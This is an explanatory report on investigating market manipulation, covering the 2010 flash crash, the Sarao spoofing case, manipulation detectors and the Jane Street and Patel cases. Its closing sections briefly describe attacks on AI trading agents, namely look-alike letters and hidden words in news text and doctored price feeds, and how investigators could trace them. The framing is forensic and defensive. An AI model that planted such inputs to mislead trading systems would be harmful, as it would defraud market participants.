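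The next step is to check whether the clocks used for different records agree. Index futures traded in Chicago and many shares traded in New Jersey, and light takes nearly four milliseconds to travel between the two. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders in New Jersey for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, began to respond 7 to 8 milliseconds after a price change in Chicago. If the Chicago clock had run 10 milliseconds fast, the response would have seemed to come before the price change. Investigators can look for such errors by comparing orders that appear in both a broker's and an exchange's records, because the broker must have sent each order before the exchange received it.

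Trade reports can also arrive late. During the crash, the delay before SPY trades reached the public feed grew to 90 seconds. Aldrich and colleagues could not tell whether the delay was only a symptom of heavy trading or whether the outdated prices drove traders away.

Once the messages are in sequence, a program rebuilds the order book by applying them one at a time. Suppose the book starts with 300 contracts for sale at 1,150.25 and 400 at 1,150.50. One message adds 600 at 1,151.00, the next moves those 600 down to 1,150.75, a third records the purchase of 100 of the 300, and the last cancels the 600. A list of trades would contain only the purchase of 100 contracts, although every trader watching the feed could see the offer of 600. If the exchange recorded a purchase at a price where the rebuilt book has nothing for sale, a message is missing or out of place.

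Investigators then match each order to its owner. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), every order carries a code that the broker assigns to the trader. One person may have several codes, or trade through a company or several brokers, so investigators also need the brokers' customer files.

Investigators can now measure who traded first and who traded most, but trading first or most doesn't make a trader the cause of the crash. The first seller may only have reacted fastest to news, and someone who bought 10,000 contracts and sold 10,000 traded a great deal but added nothing to net order flow.

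The hardest step is to estimate what would have happened without the suspect's orders. Suppose the order book held sell orders for 10,000 contracts, including 2,500 from the suspect, and buy orders for 5,000. Removing the suspect's orders changes the order imbalance from −0.33 to −0.20. This is exactly the imbalance other traders would have seen, but it doesn't show how they would have responded. Researchers estimate that by measuring how prices responded to similar imbalances on other days, or by simulating the market. Rerunning the other traders' software would be more direct, but its owners would need to have kept it and be willing to share it.

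### What the records contain

American regulators had no single audit trail in 2010, so they had to merge records from different exchanges and brokers. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes this as cumbersome and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which they declared complete in July 2024. It tracks each order in American shares and listed options from creation to cancellation or execution, including routing and any changes. It collected 154 trillion events in 2024.

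The trail no longer contains customers' names. In January 2026 the SEC let the exchanges delete names, addresses and years of birth. A regulator who finds a suspicious customer code must now get the name from another source, such as an older system for requesting records from brokers. Linked order histories are due at 8 a.m. on the fifth day after the trade, according to Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025), though regulators can ask for a preliminary version sooner.

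The plan for the trail, which the SEC approved in 2016, lets exchanges' clocks differ from the national time standard by 100 microseconds and brokers' clocks by 50 milliseconds. Two brokers' clocks could therefore differ by 100 milliseconds within the rules, more than ten times as long as markets in New Jersey took to respond to Chicago's. Investigators therefore have to rely on the exchanges' time stamps to put orders from different brokers in sequence. European rules that took effect in 2018 set a limit of 100 microseconds for high-frequency traders, one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for trading by phone.

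Europe has no consolidated trail of orders. Each exchange keeps its own order records for five years and gives them to its regulator on request, so an investigator who suspects manipulation across several countries has to combine records from different exchanges. The records include a code that identifies which person or algorithm at the firm made the trading decision. Regulators could use that code to measure how much of the selling after a hoax was automated, but not to determine why an algorithm sold.

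The American audit trail does not cover futures, so it would not have recorded the deceptive orders of May 2010 even if it had existed then. It also leaves out trading on foreign exchanges and in cryptocurrencies. A blockchain publicly records transfers between accounts, but most large crypto exchanges keep their order books on their own computers, so outsiders depend on the exchange for a full record.

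The trail's finances are also unsettled. The SEC had expected it to cost about $56 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding rules, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Since March 2026 a temporary arrangement has split the trail's cost for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

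On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to run the Consolidated Audit Trail itself, with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report nearly the same data as now, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* reported in August that such a change was unlikely before late 2027.

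In March 2026 the SEC allowed the trail's operators to delete all data older than three years. This less publicized change may matter more to investigators, because prosecutors took nearly five years to bring charges over the flash crash.

### Four and a half minutes in 2010

Share prices had been falling all day on May 6, 2010, because of the debt crisis in Greece. Between 2:41 and 2:45:28 p.m., the main indices dropped another 5% to 6%. The fall was steepest in the E-mini, a futures contract on the CME that is worth $50 times the S&P 500. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the contract's price began to rise. Some shares later traded at absurd prices. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

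The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, investigated the crash together. The final report in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), released on September 30, attributes the crash to a nervous market and one huge sale. At 2:32, Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts as protection against further falls. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the report's summary.

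The program sold at a rate tied to trading volume, "without regard to price or time", as Mother Jones' *What Caused the Flash Crash?* (2010) quotes from the report:

contracts to sell this minute = 9% × contracts traded in the previous minute

If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. The rule treats high volume as a sign of plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. According to the staff report, high-frequency traders did this. In 14 seconds just before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but ended up holding only about 200 more. The extra volume made the program sell faster, although hardly anyone wanted to keep what it sold.

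CME Group disputed this account in its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010), pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of volume while the program was running. This argument is weaker than it looks, because most traders that day both bought and sold, whereas Waddell & Reed only sold. A better objection is that the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the price hit bottom, and sold the rest as the price recovered. The sale did so much damage only because the market was in poor condition.

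Three CFTC researchers and the economist Albert Kyle, whose price-impact formula appears in the first section, used confidential audit-trail data to examine the high-frequency traders. In *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), a separate study from Aldrich's of the same title, they sorted more than 15,000 accounts into six groups by how they traded. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. In a 2014 version, they concluded that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by rushing to trade ahead of others. Behavior that does little harm on an ordinary day may thus have deepened the fall once a very large seller appeared.

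*The Flash Crash*, a third study, by Menkveld and Yueshen, examines the links between markets. When futures become cheap in Chicago, arbitrageurs normally buy them there and sell SPY or the underlying shares elsewhere, which spreads the selling across buyers in many markets. Using data from Waddell & Reed, Menkveld and Yueshen found that these price links broke at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, and stayed broken for about nine minutes. The seller then had to rely on the few buyers in Chicago. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

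Message data from Aldrich and colleagues rule out a communication failure as the cause of the broken links, because orders in New Jersey kept responding to Chicago at the usual speed until the pause. The researchers suspect that arbitrageurs had bought so many futures that they reached their risk limits, but did not have the firms' accounts to check this.

These explanations are compatible, and none of them involves deception. A large sale could have started the fall, fast traders could have sped it up, and the loss of arbitrage could have left the seller with too few buyers.

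### Finding Navinder Sarao

Prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, who worked from his home in Hounslow, west London. He did not stand out in the trading data because his largest deceptive orders never traded. According to the FBI affidavit in the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2015), at 12:17 p.m. New York time on May 6 his software placed five orders to sell 600 E-mini contracts each, at prices slightly above the best offer. He later added a sixth. Whenever the market moved, the software moved the orders too, so that they would not trade. It replaced or changed them more than 19,000 times before he cancelled them at 2:40:12 p.m.

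These orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders visible in the book. If each contract is counted again every time its order changed, Sarao modified over 20 million contracts that day, more than everyone else in the E-mini market combined. Between 1:33 and 2:45 he also placed 135 smaller orders, each for 188 or 289 contracts, and cancelled 132 of them. His profit for the day was about $879,000.

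The CME had already complained to his broker in March 2010 about many failed attempts to trade with orders that he had just cancelled. On the day of the crash, it sent him a letter about misleading orders he had placed before the market opened on earlier days. His orders carried his broker's code, so the exchange had the data to identify him.

Charges nevertheless took until February 2015, for several reasons. The official investigation had concentrated on large trades. Aldrich and colleagues note that its summaries of the order book did not accurately show the imbalances at issue in the Sarao case. A whistleblower who had analyzed the market data later brought the pattern to the CFTC, according to Hagens Berman, the whistleblower's law firm. The American agents and prosecutors were also still "fairly naive" about electronic markets when British police arrested Sarao in April 2015, according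 to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. Sarao later taught them how to recognize spoofing and helped the government reprogram its detection software.

Sarao also misled an exchange and regulators about how he traded. He told the German exchange Eurex in 2010 that he entered and deleted all his orders by hand. In May 2014 he told British regulators, who were asking on the CFTC's behalf, that he only rarely used orders that moved with the market. To disprove this, investigators used order data to establish the pattern of his orders, and a broker's files to identify the program behind more than 99% of the layered orders he had placed through that broker since 2012. They also used emails from 2009 in which Sarao had asked a software company for a function that would cancel an order if the market came close to it.

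He fought extradition for a year and pleaded guilty in November 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted switching on the layering program about 3,650 times over several years, including about 14 times on May 6, 2010, and earning at least $12.9 million from his deceptive orders. The spoofing charge concerned orders from March 2014, because Congress did not explicitly ban spoofing until after the crash. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors praised his cooperation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

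In a 2016 settlement with the CFTC, Sarao accepted that he had manipulated the E-mini price on at least 12 days, including May 6. He did not admit to causing the crash. According to the settlement, as quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, he "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance", which in turn contributed to the loss of buyers and the fall in price.

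### How much his orders moved the price

On a sample of days in April and May 2010, sell orders exceeded buy orders by about 3,000 contracts when Sarao's layering program was running, compared with an average imbalance of about 500 when it was not. The difference is close to the size of his orders.

But his orders were only part of the imbalance on May 6. When he cancelled them, they nearly equalled all the bids in the book. If they were at most 29% of the sell orders, other traders' sell orders totalled more than twice the bids. Some of those traders may have been reacting to him, but we cannot tell from the records.

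According to the affidavit, the E-mini fell by 361 basis points (3.61%) while the layered orders stood in the book. That fall includes the effect of everything else that happened in those two and a half hours, and other examples in the affidavit suggest that such effects can be large. On April 27, with 2,700 of Sarao's contracts in the book, the price fell about 67 basis points in seven minutes. On May 5, with 2,450, it fell about 11 basis points in 22 minutes. Standard & Poor's had cut Greece's debt to junk status on April 27, which probably explains more of the difference than the 250 extra contracts do.

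Researchers therefore looked for the average effect of such orders. Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor at Berkeley, did so as the CFTC's expert and concluded that Sarao had contributed to the conditions before the crash. Pirrong, another finance professor, argued in *A Matter of Magnitudes* (2015) that Hendershott's own numbers undermined the case. One of Hendershott's estimates was about 0.3 basis points per 1,000 contracts, and another was about 0.06 basis points in the five seconds after the largest imbalances.

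Aldrich and colleagues calculated the effect separately for different depths of the book:

price change over five seconds = β₀ + β₁ × (sell orders − buy orders in the previous five seconds)

Here β₁ is the effect of one extra sell order, and β₀ is the average change when the two sides are equal. They fitted this to 34 days of data. An extra 2,400 contracts, Sarao's typical total, lowered the price by 0.0135 basis points at the depths where he usually placed his orders. When they excluded the day of the crash, the estimate fell to 0.008 and was no longer statistically significant. A more complex model that followed prices for two minutes gave effects of at most about 0.02 basis points.

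Economists at the University of Illinois reported on farmdoc daily that on most days Sarao earned about one tick or less per contract. A tick is the smallest possible price change, $12.50 per contract, or roughly 2 basis points at the time.

| Source | What the figure covers | Size in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Whole price fall while the layered orders stood, May 6 | 361 |
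| Hendershott, in Pirrong's account | Effect per 1,000 contracts | About 0.3 |
| Hendershott, in Pirrong's account | Five seconds after the largest imbalances | About 0.06 |
| Aldrich and colleagues | Effect of 2,400 contracts over five seconds | 0.0135 |
| Aldrich and colleagues | Effect of 2,400 contracts over two minutes | At most about 0.02 |
| farmdoc daily | Typical profit per contract traded | About 2 or less |
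| For comparison | E-mini's fall in the minutes before the pause | About 500 |

Even the larger of Hendershott's estimates implies a price effect of less than 1 basis point for 2,400 contracts. If each of the 14 activations on May 6 had that effect and none of it wore off, the total would be about 10 basis points, a fiftieth of the fall. The timing also counts against Sarao as the main cause, because he cancelled the layered orders about a minute before the steep fall began, though some of his smaller orders remained. He had also run the same program for more than four hours on May 5 without the market crashing.

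However, all these estimates describe ordinary conditions. The order book on May 6 was unusually thin, and an effect that is tiny on average may be much larger when buyers are already leaving. A five-second measurement would also miss the effect on a trader who watched the sell orders pile up for an hour and then stopped buying.

Aldrich and colleagues think the crash would probably have happened without Sarao, and they argue that he could not have foreseen it. They concede that they cannot rule out that some trading programs looked for imbalances deep in the order book and withdrew because of his orders. To test this, they would have needed the programs that were running that afternoon, but they had only the orders those programs sent.

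## Statistical detectors of manipulation and their false alarms

Investigators cannot count on a whistleblower to spot every pattern like Sarao's, so exchanges, brokers and regulators use software to pick out the trading that deserves a closer look. Two numbers describe how well such a detector works:

recall = real attacks flagged / all real attacks

precision = real attacks flagged / all flags

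A detector that flags every day has perfect recall but is worthless.

### Learning what is normal

The simplest detectors measure how far a figure lies from its usual value:

score = (current value − usual value) / usual variation

Suppose traders normally cancel 50 orders a minute in a share, give or take 10. A minute with 90 cancellations is 40 above normal, or 4 times the usual variation, so a detector with a threshold of 3 flags it. A threshold of 5 would produce fewer false alarms but miss this minute.

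One figure is rarely enough to detect manipulation, because prices, volume and cancellations often jump together on a busy morning. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, can handle many figures at once by learning to compress them into fewer numbers and rebuild the originals. After training on ordinary days, it rebuilds common combinations well and unusual ones badly, so the rebuilding error serves as a score of how unusual the trading is.

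Normal market behavior also changes over time. *An Interpretable Generative Framework for Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Financial Time Series* (2026) tested detectors on simulated data that contained no anomalies. The detectors were meant to flag 5% of the data, but one neural network flagged 43% when the size of price swings drifted slowly. Retraining on recent data can help, unless that data includes manipulation. A detector trained on data from Sarao's years of layering might have learned to treat his orders as normal.

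### Rules, labelled cases and unlabelled data

With a fixed rule, a person defines in advance what is suspicious. For example, an exchange might flag any account that cancels most of its large orders soon after trading on the other side of the book. Such a rule is easy to explain in court, but honest market makers often trade this way too. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts from rule-based monitoring are false.

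A model trained on labelled cases learns how manipulation differs from ordinary trading. It needs many examples, and most known ones come from prosecutions, so it learns to recognize the kinds of manipulators who get caught. An autoencoder needs no labelled cases and may detect a new scheme. But it flags rare events whether or not they are dishonest, so a genuine profit warning can cause a false alarm.

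Money-laundering detection, a neighboring field, shows the trade-off between catching cases and avoiding false alarms. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) used 1.43 million artificial transactions, including 1,697 cases of laundering. A fixed rule flagged about 150,000 transactions and caught 525 cases, a recall of 31% and a precision of 0.35%. A model trained on labelled cases flagged only 72 transactions, 64 of them correctly, for a precision of 89% but a recall below 4%. Models trained without labels did worse than the labelled model when allowed a similar number of alerts. Market regulators have far fewer labelled cases.

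### Detecting spoofing

Some researchers create their own labels. Kularatnam and Stathaki (2024), in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, wrote a program that marked suspicious sequences in the order books of five securities, including Google and IBM. They then trained a neural network to reproduce the marks. It was right 91% of the time, but only at telling suspected spoofing with buy orders from suspected spoofing with sell orders. When they added ordinary trading as a third possibility, accuracy fell only to 86%, but the F1 score fell from 80% to 46%. That score combines the two measures defined above:

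F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Most trading is ordinary, so even a detector that flags nothing can have high accuracy. The 46% also measures agreement with another program's labels, which no expert had confirmed. Kularatnam and Stathaki call their results preliminary and propose expert review as the next step.

Later work has improved on this, but not enough to trust an alert on its own. Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, inserted artificial spoofing into one day of data for Cisco, Tesla and Intel. A standard detector trained without labels had a recall of 74% and a precision of 16%. Their best model, which learned from some labelled examples, reached 95% and 40%, so three in five of its alerts were still false. Real spoofers may also behave differently from the artificial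 ones.

*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* estimates, without using labels, whether a spoofer could expect to profit from placing each large order on the crypto exchange Coinbase. It found that this was true of 31% of the large orders. This figure measures opportunity rather than intent, because an honest investor's large order can move the price in the same way.

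### The case against Jane Street

A regulator's list of suspect days is a more realistic test. The most detailed recent list comes from India's markets regulator, SEBI, which accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating an index of 12 bank shares. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) contains the text of SEBI's interim order.

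The alleged scheme relied on options, contracts whose value depends on the index's level when they expire. On the morning of January 17, 2024, an expiry day, Jane Street bought about $510 million of bank shares and related futures. At the same time, it built an options position more than seven times as large that would profit if the index fell. In the afternoon it sold nearly all the shares and futures it had bought. SEBI puts the day's profit on options at about $87 million.

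SEBI alleges that the morning purchases held the index up, causing other traders to overpay for options that gain when it rises and to sell options that gain when it falls too cheaply. That day, options turnover was 353 times the turnover in the 12 shares that set the index, after adjusting for how strongly each option's price responds to the index.

SEBI found this pattern on 15 days. It says that on three other days, Jane Street traded heavily near the close to push the final index value in its favor. SEBI ordered the firm to hand over $570 million and barred it from the market, where it had made $4.3 billion in just over two years, according to Fortune (2025).

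One of SEBI's measurements is weaker evidence than it appears. For each trade, SEBI subtracted the previous trade's price, then added up the differences separately for Jane Street's trades and everyone else's. By this method, Jane Street pushed the index up by 49,048 points that morning, while everyone else pushed it down by 49,194. Taken literally, these figures imply that the index, which stood at only about 46,500, would have fallen below zero without Jane Street. A buyer who repeatedly accepts the best offer adds to such a total even if the price does not change overall. Stronger evidence is that the firm accounted for 15% to 25% of trading in most of the shares while it was buying, and that it repeatedly bought the shares and resold them at a loss.

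Jane Street denies manipulation, as Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reported in October. The firm points to two reviews from 2024, one by the exchange and one by SEBI's surveillance department. According to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, both reportedly found no evidence that its trades had moved the index to benefit its options. The reviews covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months that SEBI later examined.

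SEBI lifted its trading ban on Jane Street in July 2025 after the firm deposited the money, according to Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*. Since then, the two have argued mostly about evidence. Jane Street wants order logs that include the traders on the other side. SEBI calls these logs irrelevant, and VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that it also called the amount of data requested "absurd". Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that the appeals tribunal reserved its decision on the request after a hearing in October 2026. The tribunal had apparently not ruled by early December, and SEBI has not issued a final order.

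### Ten out of ten

In *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, Chen and Hybinette (2026) used SEBI's list to test detectors on one-minute data for the same index and its options. They reasoned that a forced rise and collapse would show up in how fast the market changed, even if prices stayed within their normal range.

Their main measure starts from an option's delta, which is how much its price changes when the index moves by one point. They average the latest 15 readings and calculate how fast this average changes:

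velocity = |current average − previous average| / minutes between them

If the average delta goes from 0.40 to 0.43 in one minute, its velocity is 0.03 per minute. Hourly data would hide a ten-minute spike almost completely. The detectors also use each option's price and its implied volatility, which is the size of future price swings that the price implies.

Chen and Hybinette trained the models on 2022 data and set the thresholds using 2023 data, including the eight days that SEBI had listed from that year. A model flags a day when a large enough share of that day's readings look abnormal. They then tested the models and thresholds, unchanged, on 209 days of 2024, ten of which SEBI had listed.

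| Model | Listed days caught | Alerts | Precision | Other days flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 10 of 10 | 41 | 24.4% | 15.6% |
| Autoencoder, blended by market state | 10 of 10 | 41 | 24.4% | 15.6% |
| One-class SVM | 9 of 10 | 42 | 21.4% | 16.6% |
| Autoencoder with attention | 9 of 10 | 47 | 19.2% | 19.1% |
| Isolation forest | 8 of 10 | 31 | 25.8% | 11.6% |
| Type-specific isolation forest | 8 of 10 | 34 | 23.5% | 13.1% |
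| Separate autoencoder for each market state | 7 of 10 | 26 | 26.9% | 9.5% |

The one-class SVM draws a boundary around normal data, and an isolation forest looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest. The versions with market states compare each minute with others that were similarly calm or turbulent. This was meant to prevent false alarms on days that were merely volatile, but using a separate model for each state also meant missing three listed days.

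If Jane Street's trading on all ten listed days was manipulation, the plain autoencoder's precision is at least 24.4%, because some of its 31 other alerts may also have been right. SEBI began with the 30 days on which Jane Street's options profits were highest, so it could have missed smaller cases. The precision could be lower if the tribunal rejects some of the allegations. 2022 is also not known to be free of manipulation, since SEBI's examination started in January 2023.

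Flagging every expiry day might have worked as well as the autoencoder. All ten listed days were expiry days, which SEBI had singled out. The options expired weekly, so the 209 trading days included a little over 40 expiry days. Flagging them all would have caught the ten with about as many alerts as the autoencoder raised. Chen and Hybinette compared the listed days with ten others that were equally volatile and equally close to an expiry, and the velocities still differed. But they chose the comparison days from those the autoencoder had not flagged, so the velocities were likely to differ anyway.

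Chen and Hybinette also calculated how much each input contributed to the autoencoder's alerts. Option prices accounted for 40.5%, implied volatility for 39.0% and velocity for 20.5%. The mix was nearly identical for listed days and unconfirmed alerts. They consider this consistent with some manipulation days being missing from the list, but concede that extreme days in general could share the same mix. The two highest-scoring unconfirmed alerts were for June 4 and 5, 2024, when the results of India's general election moved the market.

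### The Patel case

To test the approach elsewhere, Chen and Hybinette used an American case, SEC v. Patel. The SEC's *Complaint* (2026), filed on April 20, alleges that the day trader Harsh Patel pushed up the prices of more than 400 mostly thinly traded securities and sold within minutes, on over a thousand occasions. The SEC alleges that he made more than $5 million in profit. In one alleged example, AeroCentury shares rose about 16% in 11 minutes while Patel accounted for about half of all trading, and he made $19,456.

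The options detector could not run on this data, because shares have no delta or implied volatility. Detecting manipulation from the speed of price changes alone was hardly better than chance, since prices in thinly traded shares often jump. So Chen and Hybinette scored the shape of the movement, looking for a price that rises over ten minutes and falls back within five. The trained detector did not work on the American market, although the same approach did.

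For shares in Arqit, a day of alleged manipulation scored higher than a randomly chosen other day 91% of the time. On October 8, 2021, the example day for Arqit, the score peaked at 2:33 p.m., when the SEC says Patel began to sell. For AeroCentury the figure was 81%, and the score on its example day peaked outside the alleged window. The complaint describes that day's trading in detail, but the SEC's list of dates starts later, so this list is incomplete too.

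A wider test used 31 days of alleged manipulation and 49 comparison days, each for a particular share. An autoencoder flagged 30 of the alleged manipulation days and 28 of the comparison days. Its precision was 52%, twice that in the Indian test, although it raised false alarms on 57% of the comparison days, compared with 15.6% in the Indian test.

Patel's brokers had noticed him early, and in May 2021 one of them explained to him on a recorded call how his trading was manipulating prices. According to the SEC, he continued until at least January 2024, partly through accounts in other people's names. The SEC sued nearly five years after that call, so better detection alone would not have stopped him.

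### Why most alerts would be false

The wider Patel test looked more precise because 39% of its days were alleged manipulation days. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives the general formula:

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of days with a real attack (the base rate), and f is the share of normal days that the detector flags (the false-alarm rate). In the Indian test, f was 31/199, or 15.6%. If one day in 1,000 had an attack, a detector with that false-alarm rate and perfect recall would flag the attack and about 156 normal days, so about 0.6% of its alerts would be right.

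The same calculation applies to the quantum-classical neural network that *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* used to look for suspicious accounts in synthetic data.

| Test | Recall | False-alarm rate | Attacks in the test | Precision in the test | Precision at one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian options, autoencoder | 100% | 15.6% | 4.8% | 24.4% | 0.6% |
| Patel, wider test | 97% | 57% | 39% | 52% | 0.2% |
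| Synthetic accounts | 60% | 15% | 20% | 50% | 0.4% |

Nobody knows the true base rate of manipulation. If it were one day in 1,000, a detector that caught every case would have to flag no more than about one normal day in 1,000 for half of its alerts to be right. False alarms become harder to handle as a detector watches more markets. For a single index, 157 alerts in 1,000 trading days is about one every six days, which a small team could check. Across 5,000 shares, the same rates would produce about 780 alerts a day, of which five would be right.

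After a crash, investigators already know which day to examine, and the chance of an attack is presumably higher than on an ordinary day. If that chance is 10%, an alert from a detector with a false-alarm rate of 15.6% would raise it to 42%. But these detectors react to violent price movements, so they would flag almost every crash, whatever the cause. If they flagged 90% of crashes not caused by an attack, an alert would raise the chance only to 11%.

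### Attacks that consist of genuine orders

A detector's measured recall may also fall once manipulators adapt to it. Wang and Wellman (2020) simulated this in *Market Manipulation*, using one program to make a manipulator's orders resemble normal trading and a second that learned to tell the two apart. They also tested in a simulated market whether the altered orders still had an effect. The altered orders could imitate a particular market maker's pattern. Wang and Wellman propose using them to train more robust detectors, but this prepares a detector only for variations on a scheme someone has already thought of.

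A false news report is harder to detect because the attacker need not place any orders. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, each misled agent sold an ordinary number of shares that it owned and had no reason to cancel its order. No account showed the large cancelled orders of a spoofer or the quick purchase and resale that the SEC accuses Patel of, so a detector trained on those schemes would find none of the patterns it had learned. A detector trained without labels would probably flag the fall in price, which would already be obvious. If it ranked accounts by how unusual their trading was, it might put the victims that sold fastest at the top.

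The Jane Street case is partly similar. The options traders' orders were genuine, and SEBI says they were induced to trade at artificial prices. But Jane Street, the firm accused of misleading them, had itself traded heavily, so its activity appeared in the order records. On July 10, 2024, one of the three days with alleged pressure near the close, the index barely moved in the final hour. Only records that identify the traders showed that Jane Street accounted for more than 35% of that hour's volume in futures on the index's shares.

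Adding data on news and public attention could help detect hoaxes. *AIMM-X* (Neela, 2026) combined daily prices with stand-ins for search, social media and news activity, and flagged 233 suspicious periods in 24 securities during 2024, or about ten per security. Neela describes the method as "triage rather than accusation" and had no confirmed cases from which to calculate recall or precision. A true earnings surprise also attracts attention and moves the price. To tell it from a hoax, an investigator has to find out whether the report was true and whether the programs that sold had read it.

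## Tracing a trading decision back to a false input

Order records can show that a program sold 500 shares at 2:14 p.m., but not what data the program had read a minute earlier. That data is available only if the program's owner, the broker or the AI provider kept it. With good records, investigators can check whether the program received false data, then replay the decision with and without the suspect item.

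### What to preserve

In a survey of 71 works on recording what AI agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, list what a full record of a run contains. It includes the agent's instructions, the documents it retrieved, the answers it got from tools, changes to its memory, messages between agents and the final action. For a trading system, investigators need at least the following:

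| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact bytes of all prices and text received | Whether the data differed from other copies or contained characters that people cannot see |
| Arrival time of each item | Whether the item came before the decision |
| Model version and settings | Which model to run again, and how much its answers vary by chance |
| Prompt and stored memory | Whether the owner's instructions still governed the trade |
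| Output, including intermediate results | At which step the decision changed |
| Order sent | Whether the order matched the model's decision |

The exact bytes matter because software often cleans up text before storing it. A log of cleaned headlines would no longer contain look-alike letters or hidden words, and a screenshot would not reveal them. Arrival times can quickly rule out a suspect headline, since one that arrived after the decision cannot have caused it.

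Intermediate results matter most when an attack prevents a trade, because an exchange has no record of an order that nobody sent. The look-alike letters that Rizvani and colleagues tested, for example, could stop a system from buying by hiding good news from it. The firm's log would then show a headline about Nvidia that the software had not matched to any company.

An AI trading agent does not produce much data. If it decides every four minutes and each decision takes 100 kilobytes to record, it produces about 10 megabytes in a trading day of six and a half hours. A high-frequency firm may receive many millions of order-book messages a day. The firm could save space by storing only the messages that differed from the exchange's archive and relying on the archive for the rest, but it would have to check for differences as the data arrived.

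### What the rules require

American brokers must keep a record of each customer order for three years, including its terms and the time they received it. They must also store electronic records so that no one can change them unnoticed. These rules don't require brokers to record the news that led to an order.

FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, comes closer to what the table above describes. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests, but does not require, that firms using generative AI could store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. A prompt log would normally contain the headlines an agent read, but not necessarily their original bytes or arrival times. FINRA also warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make its decisions difficult to trace.

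In Europe, trading firms must keep data on their orders for five years. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, says firms must also time-stamp, approve and record every material change to an algorithm, including any change that may alter its behavior. Replacing one language model with another should therefore count. A record of these changes would help investigators find the right version to replay, but it would not show what data that version received.

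ESMA's February 2026 briefing is not binding. According to another law firm's note, Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, the underlying EU rules do not explicitly mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments. The EU's separate AI Act requires automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk, which include credit scoring but not trading.

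None of these provisions explicitly requires a firm to keep the headline its agent read. A private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account does not have to keep anything. In that case, the broker has the order, the AI provider may have the prompt, and a third company may have supplied the news, so investigators might have to collect evidence from all three.

### Comparing copies

Suppose a program's stored feed shows a share at $141.03, while the exchange's record for the same moment shows $141.00. Investigators can check what the broker's other customers received. If those customers got $141.00, somebody probably altered the data on its way to this one trader. If they all got $141.03 but customers of other brokers did not, the error arose at the broker or its data supplier.

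Small differences between the firm's price record and the exchange's also arise innocently, usually because one copy is a few milliseconds old. These differences grow when the price moves quickly and disappear when it stands still. Nehemya and colleagues' attack adds the same prepared pattern to whatever prices arrive, so subtracting the exchange's prices from the firm's should reveal that pattern each time the attacker used it. Investigators can look up the unaltered prices afterwards, which the researchers' detectors could not do.

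This comparison reveals nothing if the misleading price came from real trades, as in the Mango Markets case.

A program can check the character codes in a company name and flag names that mix alphabets, such as one that replaces the Latin letter A with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. To find hidden words, investigators can compare what a browser displays with the text the trading software extracted from the page. Neither finding proves an attack, because some names legitimately mix alphabets and many web pages contain hidden text for screen readers.

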